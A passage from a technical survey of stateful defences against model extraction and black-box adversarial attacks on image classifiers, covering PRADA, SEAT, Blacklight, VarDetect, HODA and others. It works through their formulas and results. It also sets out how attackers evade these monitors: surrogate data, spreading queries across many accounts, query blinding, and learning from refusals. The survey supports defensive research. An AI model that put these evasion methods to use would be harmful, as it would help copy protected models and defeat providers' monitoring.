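PRADA has to store whole images. An average digit takes up 561 bytes and an average road sign 9.3 kilobytes.

| Client | Images stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker on the digit model, up to the alarm | 98 | 55 KB |
| Attacker on the road-sign model, up to the alarm | 343 | 3.2 MB |
| Honest client, 6,000 MNIST digits | 3,374 | 1.9 MB |
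| Honest client, 6,000 USPS digits | 1,804 | 1.0 MB |
| Honest client, 6,000 German signs | 3,025 | 28.1 MB |
| Honest client, 6,000 Belgian signs | 3,254 | 30.2 MB |

Honest clients take up the most storage because no alarm cuts their records short. The storage rule reduces the amount kept, leaving out 44% of the MNIST digits and 70% of the USPS digits. Juuti and colleagues estimated that a few hundred simultaneous clients would need a few gigabytes, which they considered reasonable for a cloud server. At 30 megabytes each, however, a million clients would need 30 terabytes, and images larger than these 32-by-32-pixel road signs would need more.

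PRADA is also slow, because it compares each new image with every stored image in its class. Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, ran it on 300,000 images, which took about 33 hours, or roughly 2.5 images a second. They judged it too slow for a commercial service, though part of the delay may come from their program and computer.

### Generated images

Those 300,000 images came from a data-free attack on a digit classifier, and PRADA flagged none of them. The attacker starts each image as random noise, picks random class probabilities, and adjusts the pixels until the current substitute model gives roughly those probabilities. The attacker then sends the images to the target model and trains the substitute on its outputs. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the final substitute classified 92.0% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the target model.

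Yuan and colleagues believe that PRADA missed the images because they start from Gaussian noise, which makes the distances between them too small to detect. Small distances can't be the whole explanation, because W measures only the shape of the distribution, and halving every distance leaves W unchanged. More likely, PRADA missed the images because their distances form a smooth hump. Each image starts from its own noise, so the images don't form families with a fixed step between parent and child. Random noise is also the case in which the geometric argument works best, and PRADA had already failed to flag the random-pixel clients in the original tests.

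The 300,000 images in the test came from only the first five of the attack's 200 rounds, when the substitute model was still poor and had given the attacker little guidance. The full attack takes around 120 million queries, so PRADA might have raised an alarm later. But at 2.5 images a second, it would need about a year and a half to examine them all.

### Surrogate data

Attackers who send real pictures from another source also avoid the fixed steps that PRADA looks for. All four of PRADA's designers acknowledged this within about a year and a half, in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that PRADA works against specific attacks with synthetic queries but does not generalise to others such as Knockoff Nets.

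*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) confirmed the weakness with an attack that picks the most informative examples from a public dataset. PRADA did not detect it. As *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF* explains, their version of PRADA compared each query with all earlier queries in its class, instead of with a growing set as in the original, and set δ to 0.9 throughout. The original threshold for the digit model was 0.95 or 0.96, so their version was more lenient on that model. This leniency probably does not explain the whole result, because other researchers later found similar failures. *HODA* (2021), for instance, reports that PRADA detected none of four attacks on classifiers of everyday photographs.

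*D-ADD* (2025) examines the normality assumption most directly. In its experiments, an attacker queried a digit classifier with pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, and a CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In both cases the attacker's distances formed a hump much like the honest client's, and W was only slightly lower. Replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of the CIFAR-100 pictures with genuine CIFAR-10 ones made little difference.

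PRADA responds to a mixture of two groups of distances. In the attacks it was built for, real seed images produce one group and altered images produce the other. An attacker who takes every query from a single public collection produces only one group. PRADA compares a client's queries with each other and never with the training data, so it doesn't register that the client is sending pictures of shirts to a model that reads digits.

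The same study measured how well W separates attackers from honest clients. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that PRADA rates a random sample of attack traffic as more suspicious than a random sample of benign traffic, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%, where flagging clients at random would catch 5% of attacks.

| Benign queries | Attacker's queries | Ranking score | Attacks caught |
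|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 63.0% | 4.4% |
| Clothing | MNIST digits | 50.0% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.8% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 29.8% |
| Flowers | Indoor scenes | 97.5% | 82.4% |
| USPS digits, all ten | Clothing | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| USPS digits, only three of the ten | Clothing | 96.9% | 74.9% |

On the first three pairs, PRADA was no better than chance at catching attackers. A score below 50% means that the attacker's distances usually fit a normal distribution better than the honest client's did, which is the reverse of what PRADA assumes. But PRADA did well on flowers, so surrogate data doesn't always evade it.

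The two USPS rows have the same target model and kind of attack but different honest clients. PRADA caught none of the attacks when honest clients sent all ten digits, and three-quarters of them when honest clients sent only three. This may be because PRADA pools the distances from every class. A client who sends three digits mixes fewer patterns, so the distances form a smoother hump, which raises the honest W and leaves more room below it for the threshold. PRADA's success against attacks that use surrogate data can therefore depend more on what honest clients send than on what the attacker does.

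## Finding near-duplicate queries with a trained encoder

PRADA checks the shape of the distribution of distances between a client's queries, not the size of those distances. A client who sent only slight variations of one picture could therefore pass if the distances formed a bell curve. Other monitors look for near-duplicates directly, using a neural network to decide which images count.

The method comes from work on adversarial examples. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) aims to detect attackers who have no copy of the target model and search for an adversarial example by querying it. Such an attacker changes a picture slightly, checks the label, and changes it again. The search can take thousands of queries, most of which closely resemble earlier ones.

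### Averaging the distance to the nearest neighbours

For each account, the monitor stores an embedding of every recent query. When a new image x arrives, the monitor computes its embedding E(x), finds the k closest stored embeddings and averages the distances to them:

d(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ ‖E(x) − E(yᵢ)‖, over the k nearest stored queries yᵢ

An average below a threshold triggers the alarm. The provider then cancels the account, and the attacker has to open another.

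Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a client sent them in random order. They set k to 50. An honest client's image may closely resemble one or two others but seldom resembles 50, so averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate. The gain levels off beyond about 50 neighbours. However, the monitor cannot raise an alarm until it has stored 50 queries, so every new account can send 50 queries undetected.

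Two standard attacks set off the alarm about once every 51 queries, almost as often as this rule allows. NES, which estimates how the target model's output changes around an image, took 325,200 queries on average and caused 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack, which moves along the decision boundary, took 14,720 queries and caused 288. If the attacker loses an account with each alarm, the Boundary Attack needs 288 accounts to produce one adversarial example.

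### Why pixel distance is not enough

PRADA compares images pixel by pixel, so changes a person would barely notice can produce large distances. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and adding 0.05 to each, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77 units. A slight shift or rotation can also have a large effect. The target model usually gives the altered image the same label, so an attacker can disguise every query this way and still learn from the answer. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding.

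Their encoder learns to ignore such changes. They took a small image classifier, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers, and trained it on pairs of images. In a similar pair, xₚ is a copy of the training image xᵢ that the researchers have shifted, rotated, cropped, brightened or otherwise altered. In a dissimilar pair, xⱼ and xₙ are two different pictures. Training minimises

L = ‖E(xᵢ) − E(xₚ)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(xⱼ) − E(xₙ)‖²)

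Minimizing L pulls an image and its altered copy together, and pushes different images apart until the distance between them reaches the margin m. The researchers set m² to 10, so two different images at a distance of 2 add 10 − 4 = 6 to L, while two at a distance of 4 add nothing. The encoder also saves memory, because the provider stores 256 numbers per query instead of the whole image.

Chen and colleagues measured the benefit by running disguised versions of the NES attack against the encoder and against a monitor that used pixel distance. The table shows the average number of alarms before an attack succeeded.

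| Disguise | Alarms with the encoder | Alarms with pixel distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes in brightness | 481 | 60 |
| Random scaling of the pixel values | 504 | 88 |
| Random changes in contrast | 375 | 85 |
| A network trained to redraw the image | 97 | 12 |

The encoder raised the number of alarms four- to eightfold. It made no difference against milder disguises, because they moved an image only 2.32 units and the pixel monitor, with its threshold of 5.07, already detected them.

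### SEAT: counting similar queries

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their monitor is useless once an attacker has extracted the model, because the attacker can then run the search on the copy, where the provider can't monitor it. They suggested looking for stateful ways to detect extraction, and training the encoder against a network trained to fool it. In 2021, Wagner, Zhanyuan Zhang and Yizheng Chen took a similar approach with SEAT (Similarity Encoder by Adversarial Training).

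An encoder that has seen only random alterations may fail on alterations that an attacker has calculated. Adversarial training prepares it for the worst case. For each training image x, the method searches for the small change δ that moves the embedding furthest, then adjusts the encoder to bring that altered copy back towards the original:

minimise over E: max over δ of ‖E(x) − E(x + δ)‖², with no pixel changing by more than ε

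This suits extraction by the Jacobian method, which also makes small, calculated changes to every pixel.

SEAT counts how many of an account's queries closely resemble others from the same account, and the provider cancels the account when there are too many. A running count suits extraction better than an average over 50 neighbours. If an attacker starts the Jacobian method with 100 seeds, the group made up of a seed and its altered copies doubles every round, so it contains only 32 images after five rounds and 3,200 queries. No image can have 50 others derived from the same seed before the sixth round. But each query from the 101st to the 200th is an altered copy of an earlier one, so a count can climb quickly in the first round.

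The SEAT paper reports that the monitor makes extraction 3.8 to 16 times as costly, even for adaptive attackers, who know how it works and change their queries to pass it. If accounts are the main cost and one would otherwise have been enough, the attacker needs 4 to 16. That could deter a student with one credit card, but it would hardly hinder the operators who, according to Anthropic, used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude.

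SEAT also counts near-duplicates within only one account at a time, a limit that Khilar notes in most deployed defences. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes SEAT as assuming that an attacker carries out a complete extraction through a single account. If the attacker instead sends the near-duplicates in each family through different accounts, each account contains only unrelated pictures.

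### How SEAT did in a retest

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) compared SEAT with their own detector in *FDINet*. They reimplemented SEAT, starting its encoder from the target model, and tried six attacks on four image classifiers. Two attacks altered real images (the Jacobian method and Juuti and colleagues' random-class variant), two used surrogate data (Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief), and two used a generator (DFME and DaST). The table shows the share of 500-query batches that SEAT flagged. Each range covers the two attacks of that kind.

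| Target model | Altered real images | Surrogate data | Generated images | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 90–91% | 45–55% | 75–77% | 0% |
| Road signs | 74–77% | 55–65% | 85–89% | 4% |
| Faces | 79–89% | 0% | 79–90% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | 69–73% | 62–63% | 81–87% | 2% |

In the same test, PRADA flagged 97% to 100% of the batches of altered images but at most 39% of the batches from other attacks. On CIFAR-10 it also flagged 36% of benign batches. SEAT did slightly worse than PRADA on the attacks PRADA was built for and much better on the rest.

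SEAT is weak against attacks that use surrogate data. If every query is a different photograph, there are few near-duplicates to count, and SEAT flagged nothing on the face model. Yao and colleagues list SEAT among the defences that don't cover this kind of attack, yet in their own results it flagged about half of the batches or more on the other three models. They don't explain why. Public collections may contain near-duplicates, since a set of road-sign photographs is likely to show the same signs many times. The encoder may also have placed pictures of the same class close together, because it started out as a classifier. In either case, detection depends on which pictures the attacker uses, and an attacker can remove near-duplicates before sending any queries.

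On CIFAR-10, the two attacks that SEAT caught most reliably, which alter images, produced much worse copies than the two it missed most often, which use surrogate data. Yao and colleagues found that the correct label was among the copy's top three predictions 55% and 63% of the time for the image-altering attacks, and 95% and 97% of the time for the surrogate-data attacks.

SEAT also needs many queries to detect attacks reliably. With batches of 50 queries, it flagged at most 11% of batches from attacks that used altered images and 9% from those that used surrogate data. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) presents an attack designed to need few queries and argues that monitors like SEAT and PRADA therefore can't stop it.

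Researchers still use SEAT for comparison. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) includes it among three query detectors for language models, although SEAT's assumptions don't transfer directly to text.

### Blacklight and PIHA

Later defences against adversarial examples tried to stop attackers from evading detection by using multiple accounts. Blacklight and PIHA keep one record of queries for all accounts, so opening a new account doesn't help the attacker. When a query is too similar to an earlier one, the provider refuses to answer it but leaves the account open.

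Searching every customer's queries with an encoder would be slow, so Blacklight and PIHA use hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into short segments, hashes each segment and keeps 50 of the hashes. Two slightly different images still share many hashes, and the monitor can look these up almost instantly. PIHA instead hashes features of the image's colour and texture. The Blacklight paper reports that no standard attack succeeded against the defence, even with query blinding.

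Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) overturned that result in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. An attacker can learn whether a query was too similar to earlier ones from whether it was refused or answered. Attackers who used this information to adjust their queries succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA, depending on the attack and the images. For every set of images, at least one of the six attacks reached 99%.

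On CIFAR-10, the NES attack used about 900 queries against an unprotected model and about 1,500 against Blacklight. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost from less than $1 to about $18 per adversarial example. When Feng and colleagues tightened Blacklight's threshold, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Feng and colleagues also revisited the 2019 monitor with its 50 free queries. The best attack that Chen and colleagues had found in 2019 needed 97 accounts, while Feng and colleagues needed between 2 and 21 on average, without having to fool the encoder. Newer attacks use fewer queries, and some accept any wrong label, whereas the 2019 attackers aimed for a particular one. An account multiplier such as SEAT's can shrink in the same way, because its designers measured it on the attacks that existed at the time.

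### The repairs of 2026

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) proposed two changes in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*. In the first, the monitor adds a secret random offset to the pixel values and rounds some of them up at random. This makes the hashes harder to predict, so an attacker has more trouble working out which image edits will get a query past the check.

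The other change is a second test to reduce false alarms. Successive frames from a fixed camera look nearly identical, and Blacklight flagged 96% to 100% of benign sequences of such frames. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight to stop these false alarms, it caught only 41% to 53% of attacks.

Their second test examines how the target model's answers change over time. It takes the probability that the model gives to one class, the label of the first image in the sequence, and follows it through all the similar queries. An attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. In camera footage, it should go up and down at random. The monitor checks for drift with the Ljung-Box statistic,

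Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

where n is the number of queries and rₖ is the correlation between each probability and the one k queries earlier. A large Q means that the sequence has a pattern. The test needs at least 15 similar queries.

The combined monitor detected every attack and raised no false alarms in a trial with 100 attack sequences and 300 benign ones for each of two image collections. The camera result may not hold everywhere, since fading daylight could also cause a probability to drift.

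The evidence on adaptive attackers is mixed. Lee and colleagues ran two attacks of the kind Feng and colleagues had introduced, and neither succeeded against the new hashes within 50,000 queries. But on CIFAR-10, neither succeeded against ordinary Blacklight either, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. Lee and colleagues' 2026 versions were probably weaker. Their results on larger ImageNet photographs are more convincing, because the attacks beat ordinary Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time there.

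Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that several of these defences share weaknesses. They too tried randomness, and found that cropping and resizing images at random cut attack success rates by up to 26.5%.

### What carries over to extraction

The lesson about refusals applies to any monitor that responds to individual queries. Cancelling an account reveals less than refusing a query, because the attacker loses an account each time they learn from a decision. Chen and colleagues estimated that working out their encoder's behaviour this way would take thousands of accounts. They also suggested cancelling accounts only at preset query totals, each 10% higher than the last, so that the timing doesn't show which query caused the alarm. This delay gives the attacker at most 10% more queries.

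Keeping one query record for all accounts would help against the Jacobian method, because it would group similar queries that an attacker had spread across accounts. But honest customers of a product-recognition service may well upload the same catalogue photograph, and refusing a query because it matches another customer's can reveal what that customer sent.

The drift test would probably work less well. The Jacobian method pushes each family of images towards the decision boundary, so the target model's confidence should fall from one generation to the next. But with 100 seeds, a family doesn't reach 15 members until the fourth round, when the attacker has sent more than 800 queries. The monitor would also have to pick out each family from the hundreds of unrelated queries sent in between.

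The most important difference is that an extraction attacker can copy a model by sending unrelated photographs, so a similarity monitor will refuse few of the queries even if its rule stays secret. An attacker searching for an adversarial example has to stay close to one picture, and so has to find out how much similarity the monitor tolerates.

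## Comparing a client's recent queries with the training data

A monitor that counts similar queries will find few among unrelated photographs, but the photographs may still differ from what the service usually receives. The provider's training data, which PRADA ignores, shows roughly what honest clients send. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced VarDetect, a monitor that uses this data. VarDetect's four designers had all worked on ActiveThief, one of the attacks that PRADA missed.

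VarDetect uses an encoder to turn each image into an embedding, then uses a statistical test to compare the embeddings of a client's last 100 queries with those of the training images.

### An encoder that separates real images from noisy ones

The encoder comes from a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. For each image x, the encoder outputs the centre μ(x) and the spread σ(x) of a bell curve in a space of 32 dimensions, called the latent space. The system draws a random point from that curve, and the second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from the point. Training minimises

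L = L_latent + ρ · L_recon

L_recon is the average squared difference between the images and their rebuilt versions, and Pal and colleagues set its weight ρ to 0.5. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, L_latent pulls the curves for all images towards one central curve. VarDetect uses two central curves, one for the confidential training images, C, and one for a set of outliers, O:

L_latent = average over C of KL(N(μ(x), σ(x)²) ‖ N(μ_C, σ_C²)) + average over O of KL(N(μ(x), σ(x)²) ‖ N(μ_O, σ_O²))

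N(μ, σ²) is a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The curve for training images is centred at 0 in each of the 32 dimensions, the curve for outliers is centred at 5, and both have a spread of 1. If the encoder also outputs a spread of 1, each KL term is half the squared distance between the encoder's centre and the centre of the target curve. The KL term for an outlier is ½ × 32 × 5² = 400 if it is encoded at the training centre and 0 if it is encoded at the outlier centre.

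The provider makes the outliers from its own training images, so it needs no examples of attacks. It blends each image x with an image n of random noise:

outlier = τ · x + (1 − τ) · n

Here τ is the weight of the real image, and any pixel value outside the permitted range is set to the nearest limit. Pal and colleagues considered using adversarial examples as outliers. They decided against it because they didn't want to tailor the monitor to one kind of attack, and because attackers can easily fool networks trained to detect adversarial examples.

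This training doesn't force the encoder to put a clean photograph of a dog near the noisy images. But in a test with a clothing classifier, three kinds of attack queries landed away from the training images and closer to the outliers. Pictures of clothing types the encoder had never seen landed closer to the training images.

### Measuring the gap between two sets

VarDetect compares the two sets of embeddings using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are as distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest gap between the two sets' averages that any function from a chosen family of smooth functions can produce. In practice it comes down to averages of a similarity score k, called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards zero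 as they move apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

In this formula, σ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. For sets X and Y,

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) − 2 × average of k(x, y) + average of k(y, y′)

The first average covers all pairs within X, the last covers all pairs within Y, and the middle one covers all pairs with one point from each. If the sets match, points are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms cancel.

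Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, the training set is 0, 1 and 2, and σ is 1. An attacker's queries have the embeddings 4, 5 and 6. The average similarity is 0.633 within each set and 0.018 between the two sets. MMD² is 0.633 + 0.633 − 2 × 0.018, or about 1.23, which gives an MMD of 1.11. The table adds two other clients.

| Client's embeddings | MMD from the training set 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
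| 0.2, 0.9, 2.1 | 0.06 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1.11 |

The client who sends 1, 1, 1 has the same average as the training set but still gets a clearly higher MMD than the first client, because MMD compares whole distributions. Gretton and colleagues show that, with a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

The time needed to compute the MMD grows with the square of the number of points. A full comparison of 100 queries with 60,000 training images would involve about 3.6 billion pairs. VarDetect instead draws 20 embeddings at random from each set, computes the MMD, repeats this 100 times and averages the results, which compares about 160,000 pairs in total. It also sums five Gaussian kernels, with σ set to 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, to detect both fine and coarse differences. With five kernels, the MMD can't exceed √10, or about 3.2.

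The monitor starts testing once it has stored 100 queries from a client. Each new query then replaces the oldest one, and VarDetect raises an alarm if the MMD is above a threshold δ.

### Which clients raise an alarm

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on clothing (Fashion-MNIST), German road signs (GTSR) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). They trained each target model and encoder on half of the classes. One benign client sent new images from those classes, and another sent images from the other half. Of the three attackers, one sent random pixels, one sent slightly altered real images, and one sent surrogate photographs from ImageNet.

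The thresholds tested were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5. The table gives the highest threshold at which each client's queries still triggered an alarm. They also triggered one at every lower threshold tested.

| Client | Fashion-MNIST | GTSR | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, random pixels | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Attacker, altered real images | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker, surrogate photographs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
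| Benign, unseen classes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Benign, known classes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of zero, every client triggers an alarm, because two random samples never match exactly. A threshold of 0.5 separates all the attackers from both benign clients on all three datasets. Pal and colleagues write that 0.5 "or greater" would do so, but on road signs and house numbers, the surrogate-data attacker already escapes detection at a threshold of 1. This attacker also made the best copies of those two models when they had no defence. The easiest attackers to catch are those who send random pixels, which PRADA's designers had counted as benign traffic.

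At 0.25, the strictest useful setting, VarDetect flags the client that sends unseen classes in the clothing and road-sign tests. That client could be a driver in a country with a few extra signs, or a shop that has started to sell hats. Pal and colleagues still used 0.25 to test automatic blocking, with benign clients that sent only known classes. Blocking ruined the copies made with surrogate photographs but harmed those made from altered real images much less.

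If the security team finds that an alarm was false, it can add the client's images to the encoder's training set and retrain. It is unclear how often false alarms would occur, because the table records only whether each type of client raised an alarm, not how many honest clients in a large group would.

### Honest clients who need only a few classes

The benign clients in these tests sent images from many classes. A real client may need only a few classes, which changes the distribution of its queries even if every image is typical. In the MMD example, the queries 1, 1, 1 were distributed differently from the training data, although each value was close to a training example.

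*D-ADD* compares the two sets class by class to avoid it. Its detector stores the target model's internal features for a client's last 16 or 32 queries and groups them by predicted class. For each class c, it calculates the Fréchet distance d_c between the client's features and the training features, based on their averages and on how the features vary together. With n_c for the number of the client's queries in class c, and N for the total, the score is

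score = Σ_c (n_c / N) · d_c

The detector compares a client's queries with training data from the same class, so if a client sends only sevens, it compares them only with the training sevens. When the researchers instead pooled all the classes into one distribution, the detector performed poorly on honest clients whose queries covered few classes.

The detector also adjusts for honest clients' images that look different from the training data, for example because they come from another camera. It moves each query's features part of the way towards the average features of its predicted class. If the model can't classify a query confidently, the detector moves its features a little towards several class averages at once, so the query tends to stay far from all of them. On a classifier with 100 classes, the adjustment cut the share of missed attacks from over 30% to below 5%, at a false positive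 rate of 5%.

### Filters that judge each query separately

A provider can also check each query individually against the training data, without storing the query. Atli and colleagues built such a filter to detect Knockoff Nets. They took a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, replaced its last layer with a simple classifier, and trained only that classifier to distinguish the target model's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested the filter on 10,000 other ImageNet photographs and on benign queries.

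| Target model | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 99% | 1% |
| Road signs | 99% | 1% |
| Everyday objects, 10 classes | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| Everyday objects, 256 classes | 63% | 44% |

The filter works well for specialised models but is close to useless for the most general one, whose training images look much like the attacker's. Atli and colleagues judged the filter unsuitable for that model, and they expect every filter of this kind to fail if an attacker finds plenty of images like the training data.

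Pal and colleagues object that the method assumes access to the attacker's dataset, which a provider wouldn't have. This is partly unfair, because Atli and colleagues also tested the filter on 20,000 photographs from OpenImages, a different collection, and the results barely changed. But both collections consist of ordinary photographs, so the test provides little evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who uses medical scans or computer-generated images.

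Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, dispensed with example outliers. SAME uses a masked autoencoder, which learns to rebuild images from which parts have been hidden. Having practised only on the training images, it should do badly on unfamiliar ones. This doesn't expose slightly altered real images, which it rebuilds well, so SAME adds a second check. An auxiliary model learns to give the target model's answers when shown the rebuilt images, and a disagreement between the two models suggests that someone has altered the query. With x̂ for the rebuilt image, F for the target model and F_aux for the auxiliary one, the score is

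S(x) = α · ‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α) · ‖F(x) − F_aux(x̂)‖²

where α sets the balance between the two checks. The table gives the share of honest queries that SAME flags when the threshold is loose enough to catch 95% of attack queries. Each range covers two query budgets.

| Attack | Digits (MNIST) | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate data | 1% | 44% |
| Altered real images | 27–29% | 57–58% |
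| Generated images | 0–0.2% | 8–13% |

In the test that gave the best surrogate-data result, the attacker's images were handwritten digits, like the training data, but came from EMNIST instead of MNIST. A filter that can tell the two sets apart so reliably might also reject an honest client's digits, since the handwriting and scanner would differ from those behind the training data.

A detector can work without a history of the client's queries when the images are simple. Gupta (2020), one of VarDetect's designers, tested a closely related encoder with and without a history in the master's thesis *Model Extraction Defense using Modified Variational Autoencoder*. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the version without a history rejected over 98% of attack queries and about 0.05% of benign ones.

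### What a history adds

On harder images, honest and attack queries overlap, so judging a client by many queries is more reliable than judging each query alone. On the 256-class model, Atli and colleagues' filter would flag about 63 of an attacker's 100 queries and 44 of an honest client's. If the flags are independent, an alarm triggered by 54 or more flags would catch about 97% of attackers and falsely accuse about 3% of honest clients.

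However, averaging only removes the effect of occasional odd queries. If an honest client's pictures all resemble ImageNet photographs, the filter will flag most of them, and a longer record will increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

*D-ADD* compares its detector with a method that scores a single query by the target model's confidence in its answer. Both have a false positive rate of 5% in the table. USPS digits and STL pictures represent honest clients whose images differ from the training data.

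| Benign queries | Attacker's queries | Caught by confidence alone | Caught with a history of 16 or 32 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 94.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 39.9% | 95.2% |
| Flowers | Indoor scenes | 48.8% | 100% |
| USPS digits, all ten | Clothing | 43.2% | 98.0% |
| USPS digits, only three | Clothing | 42.4% | 94.2% |
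| STL pictures, nine classes | CIFAR-100 | 42.2% | 94.3% |

Some of the gain comes from using internal features instead of confidence. But longer histories also generally separated the two groups better, so the history itself helps.

### What it costs

These methods need little storage. A hundred of VarDetect's embeddings take up about 13 kilobytes at four bytes per number, and this doesn't grow as the client sends more queries. PRADA's records took up megabytes. *D-ADD* estimates that a history of 64 queries takes 64 kilobytes and that each answer is delayed by less than 5 milliseconds.

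VarDetect needs a history of queries to test, so it answers a new client's first 100 without testing them, while a filter can refuse the very first. Attackers can also manipulate the history by padding it with harmless images. Pal and colleagues tested this attack and another that alters each query to fool the encoder.

These detectors also need enough of an attacker's queries in one account's history. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich et al., 2026) spread 200 generated queries over 100 accounts. PRADA caught 84% of the queries from one attack when they came from a single account, but none when they were spread out. Two queries per account gave PRADA too few distances to run its test, and they would not have filled VarDetect's store of 100 either.

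FlowGuard, the paper's own filter, estimates how probable each image is under a model of the training data and blocks the improbable ones. It caught 97% of the queries from the same attack, regardless of how many accounts sent them, but it also blocked 17% of ordinary images.

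## Using the protected model's own reactions to a query

VarDetect and FlowGuard each train an extra network to judge how unusual a query is. The target model can provide some of that information, because it has learned from the same training data and processes every query anyway. *D-ADD* therefore uses the model's internal features. HODA and FDINet make more use of the model. HODA checks how early in training its prediction for a query stopped changing, and FDINet checks how each of its layers responds to the query.

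### How early a label settles

A neural network goes through its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. It tends to learn typical examples first. After a few epochs, it may label a clear photograph of a truck correctly and never change that label, while its label for a dark or cluttered photograph may switch between truck, ship and car until near the end of training.

*HODA* (Hardness-Oriented Detection Approach), which Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues first released in 2021, monitors the hardness of queries. The provider saves copies of the model from several training epochs, and all of them classify each query. The query's hardness is the epoch from which the predicted label stays fixed. The provider doesn't need to know the correct label, because only the target model's final label matters.

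Suppose the provider saves copies after epochs 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the last copy is the model that clients use.

| Labels from the five copies, in order | Hardness |
|---|---|
| truck, truck, truck, truck, truck | 20 |
| ship, truck, truck, truck, truck | 40 |
| truck, ship, truck, ship, ship | 80 |
| truck, ship, car, ship, truck | 100 |

Extraction queries should often be harder for the model to classify than ordinary ones. A surrogate photograph of a lamp belongs to none of the model's classes, so its label is nearly arbitrary and can change during training. The Jacobian method pushes images towards the decision boundary, which moves a little between epochs, so their labels can change too.

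### Comparing histograms

HODA counts how many of a client's queries have each hardness and compares this histogram, g, with a normal histogram, h, made from ordinary images. The measure is the Pearson distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two:

distance = 1 − Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √(Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)² · Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)²)

Here i runs over the bins, and h̄ and ḡ are the average bin heights. The distance is 0 when the histograms have the same shape, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are opposites.

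Suppose that out of every 100 ordinary images, 60 settle at epoch 20, 15 at epoch 40, 10 at epoch 60, 8 at epoch 80 and 7 at epoch 100. Three clients have each sent 100 queries:

| Client | Queries in each bin | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary photographs | 56, 18, 11, 7, 8 | 0.003 |
| Attacker, surrogate photographs | 25, 15, 15, 19, 26 | 0.56 |
| Honest, photographs from a poor camera | 30, 14, 14, 18, 24 | 0.26 |

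The provider sets the alarm threshold without any examples of attacks. It draws many sequences of ordinary images, calculates the distance for each and puts the threshold above nearly all of those distances. In this example, chance alone would typically give an honest client a distance of about 0.01, so 0.05 might be a reasonable threshold. This threshold would flag the attacker, but also the client with the poor camera.

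Pearson distance does not measure how pronounced a histogram's shape is. A client with 28, 19, 18, 18 and 17 queries in the five bins has a distance of only 0.002, even though its share of easy images is less than half the normal share. With 100 queries, random variation would usually distort such a flat histogram enough to raise the distance above 0.05. Over thousands of queries, the variation would average out and the client could pass.

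### HODA, PRADA and VarDetect compared

HODA's designers compared it with PRADA and VarDetect on two classifiers of everyday photographs, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. They simulated 10,000 benign clients, and 10,000 attackers for each attack. Some attacks altered real images and others used surrogate data. After 100 queries to the CIFAR-10 model, PRADA caught none of the attackers. VarDetect caught those who altered real images but at most 17% of those who used surrogate data. HODA, with 11 saved copies, caught all the attackers.

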